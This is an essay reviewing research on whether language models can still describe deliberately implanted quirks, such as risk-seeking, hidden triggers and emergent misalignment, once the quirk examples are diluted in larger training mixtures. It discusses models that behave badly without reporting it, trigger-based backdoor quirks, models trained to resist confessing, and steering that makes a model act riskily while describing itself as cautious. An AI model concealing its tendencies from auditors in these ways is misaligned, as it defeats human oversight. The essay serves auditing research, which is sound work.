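# Diluting implanted quirks in larger training mixtures to test whether models can still describe them

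## What dilution is and what it would mean for self-report to fade first

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, in a long stage called pretraining. In shorter stages called post-training, it then learns from examples and ratings to answer as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. A company may fine-tune a model to make it better at legal drafting, and a researcher may fine-tune one to give it an odd habit.

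A quirk is a specific behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model, such as always preferring the riskier of two options. Researchers call a model with a known quirk a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists experiment on. Because the quirk is known, researchers can check whether a method for finding hidden behaviour identifies it correctly.

The easiest way to learn how a model tends to behave is to ask it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned risk, and the models afterwards described themselves as risk-seeking. A self-report here is a model's description of its own behaviour, given without examples of that behaviour in the prompt. If such reports were dependable, an auditor could use them to learn about tendencies that nobody had thought to test for.

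But those experiments used narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training data concerns a single behaviour. The tendencies that auditors worry about usually come from broad training mixtures in which no single dataset concentrates on them. Dilution gradually brings the experiments closer to those conditions. The experimenter makes the quirk examples rarer or more varied and checks whether the model stops describing the quirk before it stops showing it.

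### Why a narrowly trained model may be an easy case

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give several reasons for caution about models finetuned on narrow datasets. Most of a model's behaviour lies outside such a dataset, so the training does nothing to preserve it. What the model learns may be fragile and carry over poorly to related tasks. The reason most relevant to self-report is what they call salience, which means that training on one subject can make the model represent that subject everywhere, even in unrelated conversations. Slocum had implanted false facts in models and noticed that they brought the facts up when the conversation was only loosely related to the topic. After he and colleagues trained on a mix of the same kind of documents and generic text, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

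Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. They did this on the first five tokens (word fragments) of random web pages and averaged the difference. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. An automated investigator with access to these differences identified the broad subject of training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty exchanges. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

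All of that concerns what an outside tool can read from a model's activations, which is distinct from what the model does and what it says about itself. Still, it suggests why self-report might come easily after narrow training. If the idea of risk is active in the model whatever the prompt, it is also active when the prompt asks about the model's character, which would make the model more likely to call itself "risky". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov et al., 2025) gives this some support. It reports self-descriptions after training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which is about the smallest set of weights that can be added to an otherwise fixed model, and it recovers the full effect by adding one fixed vector to the activations. A change that simple is plausible when every training example repeats the quirk, but it is unknown whether a tendency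 learned in small pieces from many sources would leave anything so compact.

The existing evidence on ordinarily acquired tendencies is discouraging. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied nine models from six laboratories, testing three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct exam answer in each subject when the user pushed back. Then they asked the models to predict their own rates. Predicted and measured rates correlated at +0.04, close to zero. When the models were asked about capable AI agents in general instead, the correlation was higher, at +0.16. Showing the models the exact test items raised the two correlations to +0.24 and +0.28, so asking about agents in general still predicted a model's behavior at least as well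 as asking the model about itself. On some of the evaluations, most of the reliable variation was particular to the model, so the models did have distinctive tendencies to report.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar result for verbosity, a much plainer trait. Models' ratings of their own verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words they produced. With 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.23 to +0.47, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

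Comparing these results with those from the risk-seeking models can't show that dilution destroys self-report, because the studies also differ in their questions, models and behaviours. Betley and colleagues asked models to name or rate one trait, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them to say under which conditions a behaviour is more frequent. A model might manage the first task and fail at the second, which is harder. A dilution experiment would hold the quirk, the model and the questions fixed and change only the training data.

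Cloud and Slocum themselves also give reasons not to worry much about narrowness. Some commercial training is narrow, so the realistic range of dilution includes training with none. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's interface may well use data on one subject, and the existing self-report experiments are directly relevant to that customer's model. Post-training at the large laboratories is probably also much narrower than pretraining.

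### Ways of diluting a quirk

Dilution means lowering the share, the number or the uniformity of quirk examples in the training data. The quirk share is the fraction of all training examples that contain the quirk, and filler data are ordinary examples without it. Experimenters can dilute a quirk in several ways, and the differences between these methods matter even though they share a name.

One way to dilute a quirk is to keep every quirk example and add filler. Minder and colleagues did this with synthetic document training, in which a model learns from generated documents that state or describe a quirk or a false fact. They kept 40,000 such documents and added up to 80,000 web texts, which lowered the quirk share to as little as a third. Another way is to fix the size of the dataset and replace quirk examples with filler, which lowers both the number and the share of quirk examples. An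 experimenter can also use fewer quirk examples and no filler, which lowers the number but leaves the share at 100%. The counts below are invented, but the proportions are typical.

| Training set | Quirk examples | Filler examples | Total | Quirk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Filler added | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| Quirk examples replaced | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 10% |
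| Fewer quirk examples, no filler | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100% |

Two of these sets have a quirk share of 10%, but one contains ten times as many demonstrations of the quirk as the other, so a statement such as "the quirk made up a tenth of the data" is incomplete without the number of demonstrations. The last two rows have the same 400 quirk examples, so comparing models trained on them isolates the effect of the filler. Comparing the first two rows does the same at the larger dose, but requires a training run ten times as long. If an experimenter runs only the undiluted set and the one with replacements, and self-report drops, they can't tell whether the model saw too few quirk examples or whether the other examples interfered.

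Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fewer samples left fainter traces in the activations, and the model also learned the false facts less well. Adding filler made the traces fainter too. Even one web text for every ten quirk documents, a quirk share of about 91%, had a large effect.

A table of counts does not show how uniform the examples are. Suppose that every example of risk preference is a two-way choice between sums of money. The experimenter could keep the count at 4,000 and the share at 100% but spread the same preference over career advice, travel plans, chess openings and free-form essays. The model could then no longer lower its training error by representing gambling at all times, because the examples would no longer have gambling in common. This is close to how Minder and colleagues explain the traces they found, which they regard as a form of overfitting to a concept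 that every sample shares. When they removed the trace from the activations, the models predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three models predicted general web text better. More variety could also help self-report, since the examples would then share only the general policy, which is what the model has to describe when asked about its character. I would not guess whether variety helps or hurts self-report before someone has measured it.

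Filler can also come before the quirk examples, among them or after them. Filler that comes before does little to hide the quirk from outside tools, since every narrowly fine-tuned chat model has already been through a great deal of ordinary training. Minder and colleagues compared such models with their versions from before any chat training, so the difference in activations reflected both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning. Their investigator did about as well as when the difference reflected the fine-tuning alone.

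Filler added after a quirk has been trained can weaken the behaviour. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model on answers written from a particular philosophical outlook, which should make it less prone to self-interested misconduct. When they mixed in generic instructions from the start, with answers written by the model itself, the model kept the trained behaviour and most of its score on a hard science test. When they added the same material only at the end, the score recovered but the behaviour eroded. Partly unlearning a quirk in this way differs from learning it in diluted form. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, report that self-ratings can follow later changes in behaviour, since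 models rated themselves as more harmful after training that made them so and less harmful after training that reversed it. However, that later training targeted the behaviour directly, and neutral filler might not change behaviour and self-ratings together.

Scattering the quirk examples through a real post-training stage comes closest to how a tendency would arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one post-training stage of OLMo 2, a small model with public training data, mixing quirk examples into the original data. The resulting models were often among the hardest for outside tools to read. Cloud and Slocum had earlier listed as an open question how it matters whether the quirk examples come at the end of training or are spread evenly through it.

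The filler in a dilution experiment should also be unrelated to the quirk, or the experimenter changes the quirk along with its concentration. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a model organism that answers in French whenever a prompt contains a hidden marker. Its training set has 150 examples with the marker and 350 ordinary English ones, so the quirk share is 30%. But the English examples teach the model when not to answer in French. Without them, the model would learn a different quirk, which is to always answer in French.

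### Two outcomes, each with its own baseline

The expression rate is the fraction of responses to relevant prompts that show the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues measure it on a fixed set of prompts that should trigger the quirk, using a second language model as judge. Some behaviours, such as flattery, also occur in models that nobody trained to show them, so the original model's rate has to be subtracted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 model organisms, therefore reports the original model's rate next to that of each trained model.

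The report rate is the fraction of a model's answers about itself that correctly describe its quirk. From this we subtract the rate of false confessions, which are claims to a quirk the model was not trained to have. The correction can be large. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe its risk tolerance in one word, the model without any fine-tuning answered "cautious" 29% of the time. The version they had trained to avoid risk gave that answer every time, so at most 71 percentage points of its apparent self-knowledge came from the training. Kutsyk and Zieliński had the same problem with a control model trained only on ordinary instructions. On 55% of their questions, it gave at least one answer that matched the description "exceptionally thorough", which assistants tend to claim anyway.

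Fine-tuning of any kind could make a model more willing to admit to something, so a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may not be the best source for this baseline. Asking the same questions of a model trained only on the filler, or on a different quirk, gives a stricter baseline. Measured false-confession rates are best discussed alongside the AuditBench models, whose makers trained them to resist confessing.

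With the baselines removed, the two outcomes are:

- net expression = expression rate − the untrained model's expression rate
- net reporting = report rate − false-confession rate

Retention of a measure is its value in the diluted model divided by its value in the undiluted model. If net expression is 80% in the undiluted model and 60% in the diluted model, its retention is 75%. "Self-report fades first" most naturally means that retention of reporting falls below retention of expression. The ratio becomes useless when the undiluted model hardly reports its quirk, because small errors in the small denominator change the ratio greatly.

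### How unequal retention can arise from the scale alone

As an invented example, let *s* be how strongly a model has learned its quirk. Expression and reporting both rise with *s* along the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve is steep in the middle, where σ(0) = 0.5, and nearly flat at both ends. The expression rate is σ(*s*) and the report rate is σ(*s* − 3), so reporting needs a more strongly learned quirk to reach the same rate. Both baselines are zero. Dilution lowers *s* from 4 to 2 and changes nothing else.

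| | Undiluted, *s* = 4 | Diluted, *s* = 2 | Retention | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression, σ(*s*) | 98% | 88% | 90% | −2 |
| Reporting, σ(*s* − 3) | 73% | 27% | 37% | −2 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the quantity that the logistic function converts into the probability *p*. On that scale both outcomes fell by 2. On the percentage scale expression barely changed while reporting fell sharply, because expression started on the flat top of its curve and reporting on the steep part. Dilution in this example weakens the quirk and has no special effect on self-report. Stopping the training early would have produced the same four percentages.

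The scoring rule can also change how much self-report appears to fade. Kutsyk and Zieliński sample five answers to each question and count a success if any of them describes the behaviour. Under that rule, if the five answers are independent, the invented report rates rise from 73% to 99.9% and from 27% to 79%. Retention of reporting then rises from 37% to 79%, even though the models haven't changed.

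If a diluted model still shows its quirk in 88% of cases but reports it in only 27%, self-report has failed as a warning to auditors, regardless of the cause or the change in log-odds. That is a good reason to publish the raw rates. But the cause still matters for choosing a remedy. If weak learning explains the drop, self-report should work for strong tendencies however they arose, and auditors need to worry mainly about weak ones. If scattered training data directly impair self-report, even a strong tendency from ordinary training could go unreported.

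Real models show a lag like the one in the example. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of the French-answering model during training and scored each on how much more French it produced with the marker than without. They trained a separate adapter for each version to draw out self-reports. When the behaviour score was 0.26 or less, the model described its quirk on at most 8% of the questions. Once the score reached 0.70, it did so on more than 50%. The versions differed only in how long they had trained, and no dilution was involved. If an experimenter had reached a score of 0.26 by adding filler, the near-absence of self-reports would have looked like an effect of dilution.

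Working in log-odds throughout would repair the comparison only if both outcomes follow logistic curves with the same slope, which nobody has established. A cleaner test is to compare report rates between models that were trained in different ways but tuned to show the quirk equally often. In the invented example, an undiluted model that stopped learning at 88% expression would report its quirk 27% of the time. If a diluted model with 88% expression also reports its quirk 27% of the time, dilution has reduced self-report only by weakening the quirk. If it reports the quirk 10% of the time, that would be evidence that something about dilution itself interferes with self-report.

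Szablewski and colleagues call unequal expression a central confounder, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a model with a given quirk showed it about equally often. In earlier work by Minder and colleagues, filler reliably made models harder for outside tools to read, but it sometimes also weakened the implanted belief, most clearly in a small Llama model. When Szablewski and colleagues matched expression and used equal amounts of quirk data and filler, filler did not consistently make models harder to read. They tested this with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, filler substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Matching may partly explain why the two studies' results differ,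 but the studies also differ in other respects, including the models and some of the tools. Both measure only what outside tools can read. Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no study that varies dilution and measures both expression and self-report.

A match in expression rate that is close enough for other purposes may be too loose for comparing self-report. Most of the versions that Szablewski and colleagues compared lie within 6 percentage points of a common reference. In the invented example, models with expression rates of 92% and 98% would have report rates of 36% and 71%, a 35-point gap that dilution did not cause. Expression rates near the top of the range are a poor measure of how strongly a model has learned the quirk, and most model organisms have rates that high because their makers want the quirk to show. Matching at lower expression rates avoids this problem,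 unless they are so low that the report rates are too close to zero to compare. An experimenter would therefore need matches at several levels of expression, which Szablewski and colleagues also propose as the next step for their own question.

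## Self-report after undiluted training

### Training on risky choices alone

Betley and colleagues trained their risk-seeking models without dilution, so every training example showed the quirk. They had GPT-4o write 500 questions, each with a riskier and a safer option, and told it to avoid words such as "risk", "safe" and "chance". They gave it a random word to work into each question, so the choices covered many subjects. They then searched for trait words that GPT-4o had used anyway and removed them. The answer to each question was a single letter, A or B, and they flipped every letter to make a second dataset that taught risk aversion. According to an appendix, each full dataset has 288 examples.

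After training, the researchers asked the models seven questions, each in ten wordings. Some were direct, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety, or how much it likes risk on a scale from 0 to 100. For another, the researchers told the model only that it had a trained attitude to choices between two options and asked for one word to describe it. For the most indirect question, they set a rule that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked something unrelated, such as why cats purr. To pick the right language, the model had to apply the description to itself without stating it. Across the questions, models trained to be risk-seeking consistently reported more appetite for risk than models trained to be risk-averse.

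When asked about an unnamed attitude, the risk-seeking models answered "bold" 52% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so nearly all of those answers came from the training. Their next most common answer was "decisive", which Betley and colleagues scored as neutral. They gave it 39% of the time, less often than GPT-4o without fine-tuning, at 56%. Other preferences gave weaker results. Models trained to pick whichever option contained more apples reported their preference less clearly than the risk-seeking models did, even after ten passes through the data instead of three.

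Betley and colleagues also trained on smaller subsets, which reduces the number of quirk examples without adding filler. They measured behaviour as the average probability of choosing the riskier of two randomly generated lotteries, and self-report as a rating from 0 to 100.

| Examples | Passes through the data | Riskier lottery, risk-seeking / risk-averse models | Self-rating, risk-seeking / risk-averse models |
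|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 97% / 9% | 53 / 6 |
| 128 | 1 | 95% / 12% | 21 / 3 |
| 64 | 3 | 97% / 12% | 51 / 2 |
| 64 | 1 | 97% / 16% | 54 / 4 |
| 32 | 3 | 99% / 8% | 66 / 2 |
| 32 | 1 | 98% / 10% | 57 / 2 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | – | 56% | 3 |

Seeing 32 examples once was enough for a model to learn the behaviour and report it. The figures do not suggest that self-report fades before the behaviour when there are fewer examples, but they are noisy. The model that saw 128 examples once had the lowest risk-seeking self-rating, 21, while the model that saw 32 examples once rated itself 57. Their behaviour differed by only 3 percentage points. The additional data probably did not cause the lower rating, since the model that saw 128 examples three times rated itself 53. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, and researchers could easily mistake this variation for an effect of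 dilution in an experiment with one run per condition.

The risk-averse half of the table provides little evidence of self-knowledge. Untrained GPT-4o chose the riskier lottery slightly more than half the time but rated its appetite for risk at 3 out of 100. Training then made it much more cautious, but the rating had almost no room to fall. At least with this question, a quirk that matches what assistants usually say about themselves is a poor test of whether dilution weakens self-reports.

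There is also some evidence that models' reports reflect a quirk's strength as well as its presence. Betley and colleagues varied the learning rate, which made some models more risk-seeking than others trained on the same data. Self-rated and measured risk correlated positively within both the risk-seeking and risk-averse groups, at 0.45 in one and 0.67 in the other. The confidence interval for the 0.45 correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.74, so the relation in that group could be anything from very weak to strong.

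### The constant-vector explanation

A LoRA adapter adds a low-rank product of two small matrices to an existing weight matrix *W*. For an input *x*, the adapted layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*B*(*Ax*)

where *r* is the rank and α a scaling constant. When the rank is 1, *A* is a single row, so *Ax* is just a number, and *B* is a single column. Such an adapter can only push the activations along one line, the direction of *B*. The input affects how hard it pushes and whether it pushes forwards or backwards.

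*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* compares rank-1 adapters on a single layer with rank-32 adapters on all layers. For risky choices, a judge accepted the self-descriptions from both 100% of the time. For models trained to write insecure code, the rate was 85% with rank-1 adapters and 82% with rank-32 adapters. The rank-32 adapters did better on a game also used by Betley and colleagues, in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. They scored 72% and 68% for two secret words, compared with 66% and 56% for the rank-1 adapters. The rank-1 scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

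The study then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, which is added unchanged to the activations for every input. Vectors trained directly for this purpose matched or slightly exceeded the rank-1 adapters in all four cases. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). A vector from one domain produced accepted self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time, so the training had not switched on a general ability to self-describe. Each vector seems to encode its own subject, which leads to the self-description.

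The idea comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained adapters on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, using the risk data among other tasks. The adapters had rank 64, so they could have changed the layer's output in many different ways. The researchers recorded the change at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these changes lay along the same line, with absolute cosine similarities close to 1. The words that the risk-averse vector promoted included "cautious", "lowering", words for reduction in several other languages, and "clarinet".

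In their explanation, the original model already represents risk as a direction in its activations, because it was trained on a lot of text about risk, and many parts of the model use that direction for different purposes. Every fine-tuning example rewards the riskier answer, so a shift towards "risk" lowers the training error on all of them. The adapter doesn't learn to make this shift depend on the prompt, because no example penalises shifting everywhere. The shift is therefore still active when someone asks the model about its character, and the model answers "bold" or "risk-seeking" without examining its past choices.

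The last steps are less certain than the first. Wang and colleagues call their account a "fuzzy hypothesis", and the simplicity they found may be partly due to their method. When they trained models to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, models trained with a single-layer adapter could describe the function afterwards, but models trained with an adapter on all layers almost never could. They suspect that the larger adapter overfitted. Training that updates all of a model's weights can produce an even wider range of changes other than a constant shift.

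### A constant shift can also suppress a report

If the same shift is active everywhere, it should help self-report only when it promotes the words that a correct report needs. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a model to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes, which should instead suppress those words. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, used a program to replace the banned ingredients with fixed substitutes, and trained a LoRA adapter on the edited recipes. A second version used reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving out the five ingredients.

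On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90% with both methods. Agarwal then asked each model to list the ingredients it would use, along with any it would avoid that a traditional chef would use. The untrained model named 0.48 of the five ingredients on average, although it had not been trained to avoid them. The model trained on edited recipes named 0.16, and the one trained by reward named 0.07. Net reporting was below zero for both after subtracting the untrained model's rate, even though the training contained no filler.

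Both models also became worse at describing other cooks. When asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional version of the dish, the untrained model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time. This rate fell to 36% after training on edited recipes and 14% after training by reward. Agarwal concludes that the reward taught the model to suppress the ingredient words in every context. One would expect this under the constant-vector explanation, since a report about avoiding garlic has to contain the word "garlic". But Agarwal did not look for such a vector, so the support for that explanation is only indirect.

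Agarwal resists the conclusion that the models had lost access to their constraints, because their answers about which ingredients they would personally use predicted their recipes with 87.8% accuracy. But answering that question involves listing ingredients, which is the behaviour itself, and a model that suppressed the five words everywhere would do well on it. The analysis also records garlic as avoided only 19% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a compliance rate of about 90%. Adding twenty examples of the model stating its constraint (about 2% of the training data) did not restore self-reporting.

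For a quirk of omission, dilution might therefore improve self-report. Training on recipes in which other people cook with garlic would penalise the model for suppressing the word everywhere. Agarwal tried something similar by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out when it spoke for itself and for including them when it described a chef. The two rewards conflicted throughout training, and the final model included the ingredients almost everywhere, with a compliance rate of 3%. It is not yet known whether ordinary fine-tuning on mixed examples would separate the two cases better for this quirk.

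### What filler should do to a constant shift

The constant-vector explanation requires that the training data contain no examples on which a shift would increase the loss, and filler adds such examples. A simple model shows what effect filler should have, though it leaves out nearly everything about how real networks learn.

Let *a* be the size of the shift along the quirk's direction. On quirk examples, a shift reduces the training loss at first and increases it again if it goes too far, so the change in loss is −*ba* + *ca*²/2. On filler, assume that the original model already does as well as it can along this direction. Any shift then makes it worse, by *da*²/2. Here *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. With quirk share *q*, the average change in loss is

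*L*(*a*) = *q*(−*ba* + *ca*²/2) + (1 − *q*)*da*²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant shift:

*a*\* = *qb* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

Without filler, *a*\* is *b*/*c*. Filler lowers *a*\*, and lowers it more when the filler is more sensitive to the shift (larger *d*).

If the adapter can use a different shift for each kind of prompt, the two terms can be optimized separately. The best shift is then *b*/*c* on quirk prompts and zero on filler, for any nonzero quirk share. The table gives the best shift on quirk prompts as a fraction of *b*/*c*.

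| Quirk share | Constant shift, *d* = *c* | Constant shift, *d* = 10*c* | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 91% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At a quirk share of 100%, showing the quirk on every prompt (the constant solution) and showing it only on prompts that call for it (the conditional solution) have the same training loss, so the model can settle on the simpler one. Once filler is added, the conditional solution has a lower loss, and training should move towards it if the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The quirk then remains at full strength on the prompts that call for it.

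A self-report question such as "How would you describe your attitude to risk?" is neither a quirk prompt, like a choice between lotteries, nor filler, like a request to summarise an article. If the model treats the question like filler, the shift will be absent and the model will describe itself as an ordinary assistant would. Reports would then fade while the behaviour stayed. If the question is similar enough to the quirk prompts, the shift will appear and the report should survive. The wording could matter a great deal, because a question that mentions lotteries is closer to the training data than one about unusual habits.

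This is a hypothesis. The simple model finds the best solution for each mixture but does not account for how quickly training reaches it. With few quirk examples, a real run might stop long before the conditional shift reached full size, and then the behaviour would weaken too.

### Evidence from quirks that depend on a condition

Betley and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to dilution, though for a different purpose. They had noticed that their risk-seeking models also tended to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, though less strongly than they described themselves. A constant shift would produce this pattern. The pattern also means that part of the models' apparent self-knowledge was a changed view of people in general. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar lack of specificity in models without an implanted quirk. Other models' self-reports predicted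 a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did.

To keep the models from attributing the trait to other people, Betley and colleagues doubled the dataset. They added the same questions about six other people or characters, answered as GPT-4o would answer for them without the quirk training. They kept all the original quirk examples, which now made up 50% of the data. The models almost entirely stopped attributing the trait to others, including people who never appeared in the training data, and their reports about themselves weakened only slightly.

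Adding a large amount of data removed the general effect but left the self-report mostly intact. This is consistent with the simple model, because the added examples differed from the quirk examples in whom they were about. The trained model could learn to apply the shift to questions about "you", which include self-report questions. If half the data were instead unrelated filler, such as requests to summarise articles, the model could learn to shift only when a question has two options labelled A and B, which an open question about its character would not have.

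Triggers provide a harder test, since an auditor would have no reason to include the trigger in a prompt. Betley and colleagues trained models on the secret-word game with two different words, and the first digits of a code in the user's message determined which word the model pursued. When asked whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, the trained models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.95. Control models, trained on the same conversations with the codes shuffled so that they did not predict the word, gave it 0.75, so only the difference of 0.20 can count as knowledge of the trigger. When the question itself contained the trigger, the models described their goal about as well as models trained with a single secret word, but no model could name the trigger when asked.

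An auditor could thus still elicit reports about the goal under the same condition that produced the behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the condition would miss most of these reports and would get, at best, a vague report that a condition exists.

Wang and colleagues could not reproduce even that admission. They trained Gemma to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. The model learned this almost perfectly but became less accurate at reporting that it had a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite this result as showing that self-report is "severely limited" for behaviours behind narrow triggers. That overstates the result, which comes from one task on one mid-sized model and conflicts with what Betley and colleagues found on GPT-4o. The failure occurred with full adapters as well as constant vectors, so the constant vector can't be what caused it.

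The same experiment complicates the argument about filler. Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector on the trigger task and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. It worked nearly as well as an adapter that could respond to the prompt. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to in the earlier text. On this account, attention brings back information that favours the risky option when the trigger is present, and little happens otherwise. Restoring the original attention queries, which determine what the last token attends to, made the trigger ineffective.

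A constant vector can therefore produce conditional behaviour, and filler might leave the vector constant but change what it represents, from "risk" to something like "check for the trigger". The expected effect on self-report is much the same as if filler had eliminated the constant vector, because a "check for the trigger" vector gives the model no risk-related activation when someone asks about its character. But an experimenter who measured only whether the shift was constant would miss the change.

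A quirk can also become confined without filler. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models, a version of Qwen3-14B, was trained only on trivia questions with confidently false answers. It then gave false answers to other kinds of questions too, but only under particular system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). When the researchers asked it 100 general, open questions about its behaviour, five times each and without their reporting adapter, it never correctly described the quirk. If the constant-vector explanation is right, something in the original model must have limited where the shift had an effect.

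The prediction that filler makes reports fade first would be wrong if diluted models reported their quirks as often as undiluted models that express them to the same degree. Even if the prediction is correct, the proposed cause, loss of the shift, could be wrong. An experimenter can test this by measuring the shift on the self-report questions. The explanation would fail if reports faded while the shift kept its size and still represented the quirk, or if the shift disappeared and the reports continued.

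A further test uses a quirk that the model cannot separate from the filler by context, such as giving long answers to the kinds of questions that have short answers in the filler. The model then cannot learn to show the quirk only in certain contexts. If the explanation is right, the model's expression of the quirk and its ability to report it should weaken together. A faster loss of reporting, compared at equal levels of expression, would need another cause.

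### Whether reports and behaviour move together

According to the constant-vector explanation, a single internal change causes both a behaviour and the model's report of it. Two studies from 2026 provide conflicting evidence on this.

Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code. Both datasets are known to make models harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models again on the same questions, this time with correct answers or secure code. They scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts from 0 to 1. They also asked the models to assess themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, using forced choices, two kinds of rating and a language rule like the one Betley and colleagues had used.

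Across 15 models, including the untrained ones, measured and self-assessed harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Average scores give a more detailed view.

| | After harmful training | After corrective training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 61% |
| Trivia: self-assessed harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 | 62% |
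| Code: self-assessed harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% |

In the trivia models, self-assessment recovered much more than behaviour did. The researchers note this gap in the two smaller models, which kept much of their harmfulness after they stopped reporting it. The largest trivia model returned almost to its original behaviour, with a score of 0.18. In the code models, the averages for self-assessment and behaviour fell by about the same proportion.

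The scoring partly explains why the trivia result looks like the pattern that would worry an auditor. For each provocative prompt, Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers and kept only the most harmful, so the score falls little until the behaviour has weakened a great deal. Kutsyk and Zieliński's rule for reports, which requires only one success in five answers, has the same effect. The self-assessment score was an average, so smaller changes would lower it.

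Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. They measured how the vectors changed risk-taking in two games and answers on two questionnaires. In one game the player decides how many cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a bad one, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The researchers counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors of the same strength.

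Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or from broad personality profiles, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in the games in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own decisions in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations. Their median effect on the questionnaires was 1.8 standard deviations, within the range of random vectors. A third group, built from instructions to take risks in a particular game, affected both questionnaire answers and behaviour, but only 32% of its effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed components for superficial cues, such as a preference for large numbers.

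The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report, so Kocielnik and colleagues could combine one of each to push behaviour and self-report in opposite directions. In 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, they made the model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse.

The models Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, and so did Gemma when Wang and colleagues trained a single vector on only the choices. These results are difficult to fit with the simplest form of the constant-vector explanation. Fine-tuning on choices rewards only behaviour, so if a direction can change behaviour without changing self-report, training should learn that direction and produce models that make risky choices but describe themselves as they did before.

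The difference may come from how varied the choices were. The decision-based vectors came from a single game and kept only 7% of their effect on behaviour in the other game. The researchers built them by comparing situations in which a model would turn over many cards with situations in which it would turn over few, so the vectors may partly represent how promising the cards look. A preference for turning over cards would not help a model choose between boxes of meal vouchers and chances of winning a car. The risk data covered many such subjects, and learning a general representation of risk may have been the easiest change that worked for all of them. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices can strengthen a link between behaviour and self-report that is weak in the original model.

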